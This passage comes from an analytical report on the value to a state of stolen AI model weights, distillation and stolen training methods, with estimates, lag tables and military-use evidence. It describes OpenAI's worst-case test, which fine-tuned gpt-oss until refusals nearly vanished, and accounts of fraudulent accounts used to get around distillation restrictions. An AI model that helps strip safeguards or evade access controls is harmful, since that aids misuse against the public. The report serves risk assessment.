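Stolen weights would be harder to use than published ones. Z.ai wanted people to use its model, so it supplied recommended settings, and CAISI's scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without the wording Z.ai suggested. A company that never meant to publish its weights may also run them on private software, which a thief would have to steal or rewrite. Rewriting it might take good engineers weeks or months, but probably not years.

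A stolen weights file doesn't include the training data, the training code, the records of failed experiments or the skill of the staff. A thief can train the model further, but cannot build its successor from the weights alone. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison goes too far, because the thief would still need chips to run the model, whereas a duplicate bomb would have come with its plutonium.

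Stealing a model's weights could save a government a lot of money. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes the view that a thief could sometimes use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. But a government that wants to keep up with the next generation of models still has to pay for its own training runs, so the theft would not save it the full development cost.

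The owner also cannot get a stolen model back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that nobody has a reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies of a published model. The same is true of a stolen one.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public in 2026 either.

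Weights have also leaked without anyone breaking into the developer's computers. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA models online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

People have also stolen AI secrets other than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers.

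The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a company may never find out that somebody has copied its weights, whereas it would notice a missing machine tool. The United States learned that China had information on the W-88 warhead only because a walk-in handed the CIA a document.

### The Shadow Brokers leak

The nearest precedent is a leak of hacking tools, which, like model weights, are files that work as soon as somebody runs them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. It released the most damaging set on 14 April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix for the main weakness a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

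Others quickly reused the tools. Within about two weeks, researchers scanning the internet found that attackers had used one of them to infect tens of thousands of computers. The WannaCry attack came 28 days after the release, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The NotPetya attack, which they blamed on the Russian military, came 74 days after the release. The White House estimated that it cost more than $10 billion.

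Only part of the $10 billion in damage should be attributed to the leak. NotPetya first reached its victims through Ukrainian accounting software and could also spread with stolen passwords, so it would have done serious harm without the American tools. The release also added less for attackers who already had similar tools. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some of the leaked tools since at least March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them.

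The Shadow Brokers leak is a good guide to how quickly others can put stolen working software to use, but a poorer guide to the scale of the damage. The Shadow Brokers published the tools they had, while a government that stole weights would probably keep them to itself. The tools also ran on ordinary computers, and a frontier model needs expensive servers. On the other hand, no fix can disable a stolen model, whereas the leaked tools became less useful with every computer that installed Microsoft's fix.

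### A four-part estimate

An estimate of the uplift from stolen weights needs to cover the gap between the stolen model and the best one the thief can already run, the inference compute available to run it, the time until the thief's own models catch up, and any use of the stolen model to speed up research. Leaving computing power and research aside for a moment, the length of the advantage is simple:

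months of advantage = months until the thief's own models catch up − months to put the stolen model into service

In an invented example, the thief's own developers would need six months to match the stolen model. The thief needs two months to get the stolen model running and into the hands of the people who will use it, which leaves a four-month advantage. If that work took six months, the theft would add nothing, because an equally good home-made model would be ready at the same time.

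A thief short of computing power gains less from a stolen copy. If it wants 1,000 servers for its planned work but can spare only 250, it gets four months of use at a quarter of the intended scale, roughly equivalent to one month at full scale.

A small number of copies can still be valuable for difficult work. CAISI's method of rating models makes it possible to put numbers on this. It treats models as students and test questions as an exam, and estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each question:

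chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

In May 2026 CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, at about 800. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14 (10^1.15). GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 12 percent of the time on one that V4 Pro solves only 1 percent of the time.

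Now suppose that a thief has enough chips for 40 attempts a day with its own model or 10 with a stolen one, which is larger and slower. The numbers of attempts are invented, and the success rates are the ones above:

| Task | Own model: 40 attempts | Stolen model: 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20 successes | 9 successes |
| Very hard | 0.4 successes | 1.2 successes |

The thief would do better to keep its own model for moderate tasks and use the stolen one for very hard tasks, which might include finding unknown flaws in a well-defended computer system. For routine jobs such as translating documents, the theft could be nearly worthless even though the stolen model is much better.

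The thief can make the advantage last longer by using the stolen model for AI research. Suppose it lets the thief's researchers work 50 percent faster during the four months. They do six months' work in that time, so even after the stolen model is out of date, the thief's own models are two months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. A constant 50 percent is generous, because the thief's own models would have been improving during those months. If the speed-up fell steadily from 50 percent to zero, the gain would be one month.

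The gain compounds if better models keep making research faster. As a rough approximation,

lead after t months = initial lead × e^(kt)

where k is how much faster research goes for each month of lead. With k at 2 percent, a one-month lead grows to only 1.3 months after a year. With k at 10 percent it grows to 3.3 months. Nobody outside the laboratories has a reliable value for k, so this is the least certain part of the estimate and potentially the largest.

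### How far behind a thief would start

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight or Chinese models trail the best American ones. Their measurements are a reasonable starting point for the first and third parts of the estimate, since a Chinese thief could already download the open-weight models.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI found a lag of four months for the period after January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured only hacking ability and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) counted back from each open-weight model to the first public closed model with an equal or better score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese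 company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

The last column below subtracts the invented two months for putting the stolen model into service.

| Model and ability measured | Evaluator | Lag | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general (December 2026) | Raschka | 3 months | 1 month |
| Leading open-weight models, general (early 2026) | Epoch AI | 4 months | 2 months |
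| GLM-5.2, general (June 2026) | CAISI | 6 months | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking (June 2026) | UK AISI | 4–7 months | 2–5 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking (October 2026) | Epoch AI | 6–7 months | 4–5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general (April 2026) | CAISI | 8 months | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI, whose tests included questions developers had never seen, found it about as good as one released eight months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* also found, across 17 sets of tests, that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so the longer lags are probably more accurate for unfamiliar military work.

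These lags also measure how long catching up took in the past, while a damage assessment depends on how long the thief would take to catch up from now on. Raschka's figure for Kimi grew from 64 days to 93 by 3 December only because no better open-weight model had appeared. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was well ahead of both Kimi and the older Claude model that Kimi had matched, and nobody could yet know how long its lead would last.

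*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that rivals who steal weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", but none of the measured lags is close to that long. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen frontier weights add little value if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. That is about right for the shortest lag in the table, if the model has already been released and the thief needs two months to deploy it. With the longest lag, the thief would have half a year, which is enough time to break into many computer systems.

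The gap could also widen. Anthropic has argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped Chinese developers from evading chip controls and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with those developers, so it has an interest in both measures. But if it is right, a stolen model would give a thief an advantage of 10 to 22 months instead of a few, and the warning about years would become plausible. Successful chip controls would therefore make weights more valuable to steal.

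### Unreleased models

These comparisons all use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones.

A thief who got into a laboratory would presumably take the best model there. Suppose that model is six months ahead of the best public model, which is three months ahead of anything the thief can otherwise run. If preparation takes two of those nine months, the thief has a seven-month advantage, compared with one month from using the public model. The six-month figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. An outside analyst cannot convert a description such as "far more powerful" into a number of months.

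The thief may also have better models than the public ones. Chinese companies do not publish all of their weights, and a government could probably get access to the unpublished ones. An assessment that compares an American laboratory's secret model with a publicly available Chinese model would therefore overstate the gap.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that internal models are especially valuable targets because they will probably be good at making decisions on their own, engineering software and doing scientific research. Its argument that China's armed forces would use a stolen model is also persuasive, since they already use American open-weight ones. Some internal models are specialised for AI research. Stealing one of those early would most affect the fourth part of the estimate, where a gain of a few months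 could turn into a larger one.

### How much computing power would limit the thief

How much the supply of chips would limit a thief depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. ChinaTalk estimates that the computing power inside China is equivalent to about 1.8 million H100 chips. A hacking unit might need only a few hundred chips to run a stolen model, so it would lose little of its four months. Chips would be a more serious limit if China wanted to run the model for its entire armed forces, or to set huge numbers of AI agents to work on research.

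In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who worked on computing policy at the research organisation RAND, predicted that Chinese models would match American ones while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. A theft would immediately create much the same situation, because both countries would have the same model but the United States could run many more copies of it.

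The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario in which China steals both finished weights and the methods behind them, but never quite closes a gap of three to six months. The group's *Why America Wins* attributes this to China's shortage of chips. A scenario is not evidence, but the reasoning agrees with the estimate above. Each theft lets the thief catch up for a while, and the owner then pulls ahead again by training the next model on more chips. This assumes that the thief's extra research does not compound faster than the owner's. The assumption is supported by the fact that the owner has the same model and more chips to run it on.

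### Weights or training methods

A thief inside a laboratory might gain more by taking its methods than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats algorithmic insights as an asset to protect separately from the weights. These are the new techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, such as a way to train a model with half the usual computing power.

Stolen weights lose their value when the thief's own models catch up. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but it takes longer to become useful. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even a company that instantly knew how to reproduce a rival's innovations would need a new training run, which might take three months, while the rival kept advancing. Companies such as Z.ai also use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, partly because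 they have to find out what works. Written methods, like weapon drawings, leave out some of the tacit knowledge gained from experiments.

The comparison then depends on how long the method would have stayed secret. If the thief would otherwise have learned it in 12 months, from published research, newly hired staff or its own experiments, then after a three-month training run it has nine months of better models. That is more than twice the advantage in the stolen-weights example. If the method would have become known in four months anyway, the gain is one month.

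Methods often leak. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between companies all the time and take secrets with them. This lowers the value of stealing any one method, but a batch of recent methods, with records of what failed, could save a rival many experiments. Even with a method that doubles training efficiency, a developer with a tenth of the owner's computing power would have only a fifth of the owner's effective computing power.

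The weights are probably worth more than the methods used to build the model to a government that expects a war or a major hacking campaign within months, while the methods are probably worth more to one trying to build a competitive AI industry, provided it has the chips and engineers to use them. The two overlap, since the weights reveal some of the model's design, and the thief can train its own models on the stolen model's outputs.

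Protecting methods may burden the owner more than protecting weights, because a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers have to know the methods to do their jobs. RAND's main recommendation is to compartmentalise, so that each employee sees only what their own work requires. Brundage warns that this leaves fewer people looking at each research problem and could slow progress. That delay belongs in the countermeasure cost, and a company could incur it even if nothing is stolen.

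## Model weights: evidence from open models and distillation

There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights to study, but companies have published the weights of many models nearly as good. Researchers have tested how much such models help people who want to do harm, and Chinese military laboratories have adapted several of them. American companies have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

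Once a model's weights are stolen or openly released, the developer can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can remove the model's safeguards. Unlike a theft, an open release also gives the model to people defending against attacks.

### The marginal risk method

The usual way to judge an open release comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which defines marginal risk as the risk of misuse that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology, such as web search. Marginal uplift uses the same comparison but measures one rival's strength instead of harm done by anyone.

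In Kapoor and colleagues' method, an analyst first describes the threat, the existing risk and the defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they stressed that an incomplete study might still be right.

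The questions about defences are a useful addition to the basic formula. A published model that finds software flaws adds less to the danger if defenders can use it to fix those flaws first, while a theft gives them nothing new.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adopted a strict version of the test. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, and greater than the risk from models people could already download. The last condition applies equally to theft. In July 2024, the agency recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them (NTIA 2024).

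AI companies now use similar reasoning about their own models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the safety policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. For example, OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

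The method has also reached China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends light checks for models well below the best closed models in capability and the most intensive checks for models above them. The paper reports that, because of the dual-use risks of its GLM-5.3 model, Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model before publishing the weights.

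### How small steps add up

Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so many small increases in risk can add up without anyone objecting. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. If each release raises a risk by 5 percent, 15 releases roughly double it (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1).

The problem is even clearer when two companies publish equally good models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release added nothing, because the other model was available anyway. The two marginal risks add up to zero, but the joint effect may be large, because nobody would have had such a model if neither company had published. The same problem affects machine tools. If a French firm had already sold the Soviets good machines for making propellers, Toshiba's sale did less harm, but allowing both sales did more harm than an assessment of either sale alone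 would show.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare a new model with the technology of a past year, such as 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. The second comparison can make every model look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. Developers often don't say clearly which comparison they use.

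Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. This argument is good for a single company only if the company can judge the other model correctly. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies usually can, since they may know little about a competitor's safeguards. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* objects that the argument also works against cooperation, because the companies could instead agree not to build any model that poses an unacceptable risk.

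Defenders of open models worry more about needless restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should restrict powerful open models only when evidence makes them reasonably confident that the models pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. But NTIA warned that such evidence might appear only after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

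An assessment can avoid most of this dispute by reporting two estimates. The first is how much one release or theft added, compared with the best models available today. The second is how much the rival has gained from all releases and thefts since a fixed date.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

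The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model lost little or none of its ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
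| Other open-weight models | Generally the most capable; 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on outside tests | Not compared |
| Human experts | Strong on written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Not compared |

The researchers concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. None of the models could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. The hacking version often failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

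The biology comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues gave special training to gpt-oss but not to the rival models. An attacker could have trained DeepSeek's model the same way. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the special training and without web browsing.

However, the study may understate how dangerous a trained version could become, because the training data were limited and the supporting software was simple. A determined government could improve both. Wallace and colleagues also recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk, for the same reason that critics of small steps give.

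OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, which contributed to its decision to publish the model. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised the approach for relying on a changing standard and on internal rules without outside oversight. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran some of the biology tests, but OpenAI decided whether to publish. Transformer also noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

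The hacking results are now badly out of date, as Z.ai's caution with GLM-5.3 suggests, but the design would work well after a theft. The owner, who still has the stolen model, could give it and the best freely available model the same further training, then compare them on the tasks the thief probably cares about. This would give a much better estimate of the gap between them than public test scores.

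### Trials with people

A test score measures what a model can do, while a human uplift trial measures what people can do with it. Researchers randomly assign similar people to attempt a task either with the model or with only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare the results:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Random assignment largely removes the selection bias that makes studies of nuclear assistance so hard to interpret.

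Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. OpenAI ran one of them, with 50 biologists and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance.

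Written plans only imperfectly predict practical results. In a trial published in 2026, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt biology tasks over eight weeks. About 5 percent of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The need for tacit knowledge may explain why models that answer written questions well did not help more in the laboratory.

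Trials need many participants to detect a moderate effect. If a model doubles the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, researchers need roughly 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the model is harmless.

Few public trials test military tasks, partly because companies design their tests around other dangers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that nearly all published company safety policies set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's biology threshold concerns help for novices, but a state weapons laboratory employs experts, who may gain much less from the same advice, or much more because they know how to use it.

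Military work is also hard to study in a trial. Planning an air campaign takes a whole headquarters, and researchers could not recruit 200 of them for each group. The details are often secret, and an army that ran such a trial would have good reason not to publish it.

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. That was a sensible reason for caution, but it doesn't measure how much the models would help, so it can't replace the missing trials.

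### ChatBIT and Meta's reply

In late 2024, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reported that researchers from China's Academy of Military Sciences had adapted Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military use. The researchers called their version ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence from public sources and answering military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce the ban on a model that anyone could download.

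*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, while Vicuna's description was wrong.

The comparison shows that extra training on military material helped a small model answer military questions, but not that it improved anyone's intelligence work. A matching score can reward an answer for using the expected words, and the comparison didn't include analysts working without either model.

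According to Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Reuters reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4, but it was unclear what "capable" meant or whether anyone was using ChatBIT. The 90% figure describes those other models rather than ChatBIT, and it probably comes from Vicuna's developers, who claimed that their model had about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4.

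Meta replied that a single outdated version of Llama was "irrelevant" because Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American companies. Meta was defending its own product, but by late 2024 the argument was largely right, and it has become stronger since. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with leading Western models and that Alibaba's Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

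The reply is weaker for early 2023, when Meta first released Llama and China had few comparable open models. The Chinese company Baichuan published a 13-billion-parameter model that July, about five months after Llama. But Baichuan's first model, released in June, used the same basic design as Llama, so the Chinese substitute drew partly on Meta's work. Llama probably saved Chinese military researchers some months at first, and may have helped them more through the Chinese models that followed it than through ChatBIT.

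A lesser-known project provides better evidence of uplift. Cheung reports that researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulated air battle, while a conventional AI program made the moment-to-moment decisions. Adding the language model raised reward scores by about 25 to 31 percent.

That is at least a comparison with and without a model, but the reward is a score the researchers defined, and a 30 percent higher score does not mean that 30 percent more aircraft would survive. The result also measures the value of adding a language model, without showing how much Llama adds over a Chinese model that could have done the same job. Cheung's conclusion that such adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities" goes further than this evidence supports.

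### Chinese models in the Chinese military

By 2025, the Chinese military was mostly requesting Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters separately found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen.

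The requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed cover a wide range of work. In August 2025, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, analysing flight paths and comparing images. Others wanted to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks or produce propaganda.

These documents are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how well the systems work. In its investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters said it could not establish whether suppliers had built all the products. The Jamestown Foundation found that some pilot projects were under way but described adoption as "nascent".

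Chinese military researchers disagree about the benefits. The chairman of a science committee at the Shenyang institute that designs fighter aircraft said his team was using DeepSeek and praised its potential for aeronautical research. Other specialists reported unstable outputs, including overly aggressive target assignments, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

DeepSeek's full V3 model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so a drone would have to carry a much smaller and less capable version. This casts doubt on one paper's argument that DeepSeek's models are small enough for drones because they are about an eighth the size of GPT-4.

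Praise from users is weak evidence too. In early 2025, the American evaluator METR studied 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools. The tools made them 19 percent slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people can still misjudge how much a tool helps them.

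The public evidence therefore shows adoption, with a few hints of better performance in simulations. It still helps in estimating the effect of a theft. Chinese units already know how to obtain, adapt and test language models, so they would probably put a stolen one to use faster than an organisation starting from nothing.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without the weights. A developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Unlike someone who steals the weights, the developer needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. The stronger model's owner can also notice the questions and close the accounts sending them.

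In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

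Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account records. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek responded to an earlier accusation. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained its V3 base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This response covers an older model and does not address the later allegations about Claude.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained, just as the number of Soviet documents was. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, thought 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to DeepSeek. Moonshot and MiniMax had enough exchanges to be useful for training, but outsiders do not know how many of the answers the companies used.

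DeepSeek's experiments give a rough idea of how much distillation can achieve. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its much stronger R1 model. The trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47 percent.

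This is a large gain from fewer examples than Anthropic attributed to Moonshot or MiniMax. But it probably overstates what a company could get from Claude, because DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, and American companies usually hide or summarise theirs. The student was also much smaller than its teacher, and a developer whose own model is already close to the frontier has less to gain. DeepSeek's researchers thought that going beyond the frontier would still take stronger base models and more training by trial and error.

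The military uplift is smaller still, because it depends on whether the Chinese armed forces adopt the improved model and on what its developer would have done otherwise. The developer could have distilled an open-weight model, paid experts to write examples or spent more computing power on trial and error. As a hypothetical example, if distillation kept Chinese models six months behind American ones instead of eight, military users would get each level of ability two months earlier. This gain would last as long as the distillation continued, unlike the advantage from a single stolen model.

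Researchers could narrow the range by training two copies of the same open model with equal computing budgets, one with a closed model's answers and one without. They would still need the Chinese companies' training records to determine how many answers those companies collected and used.
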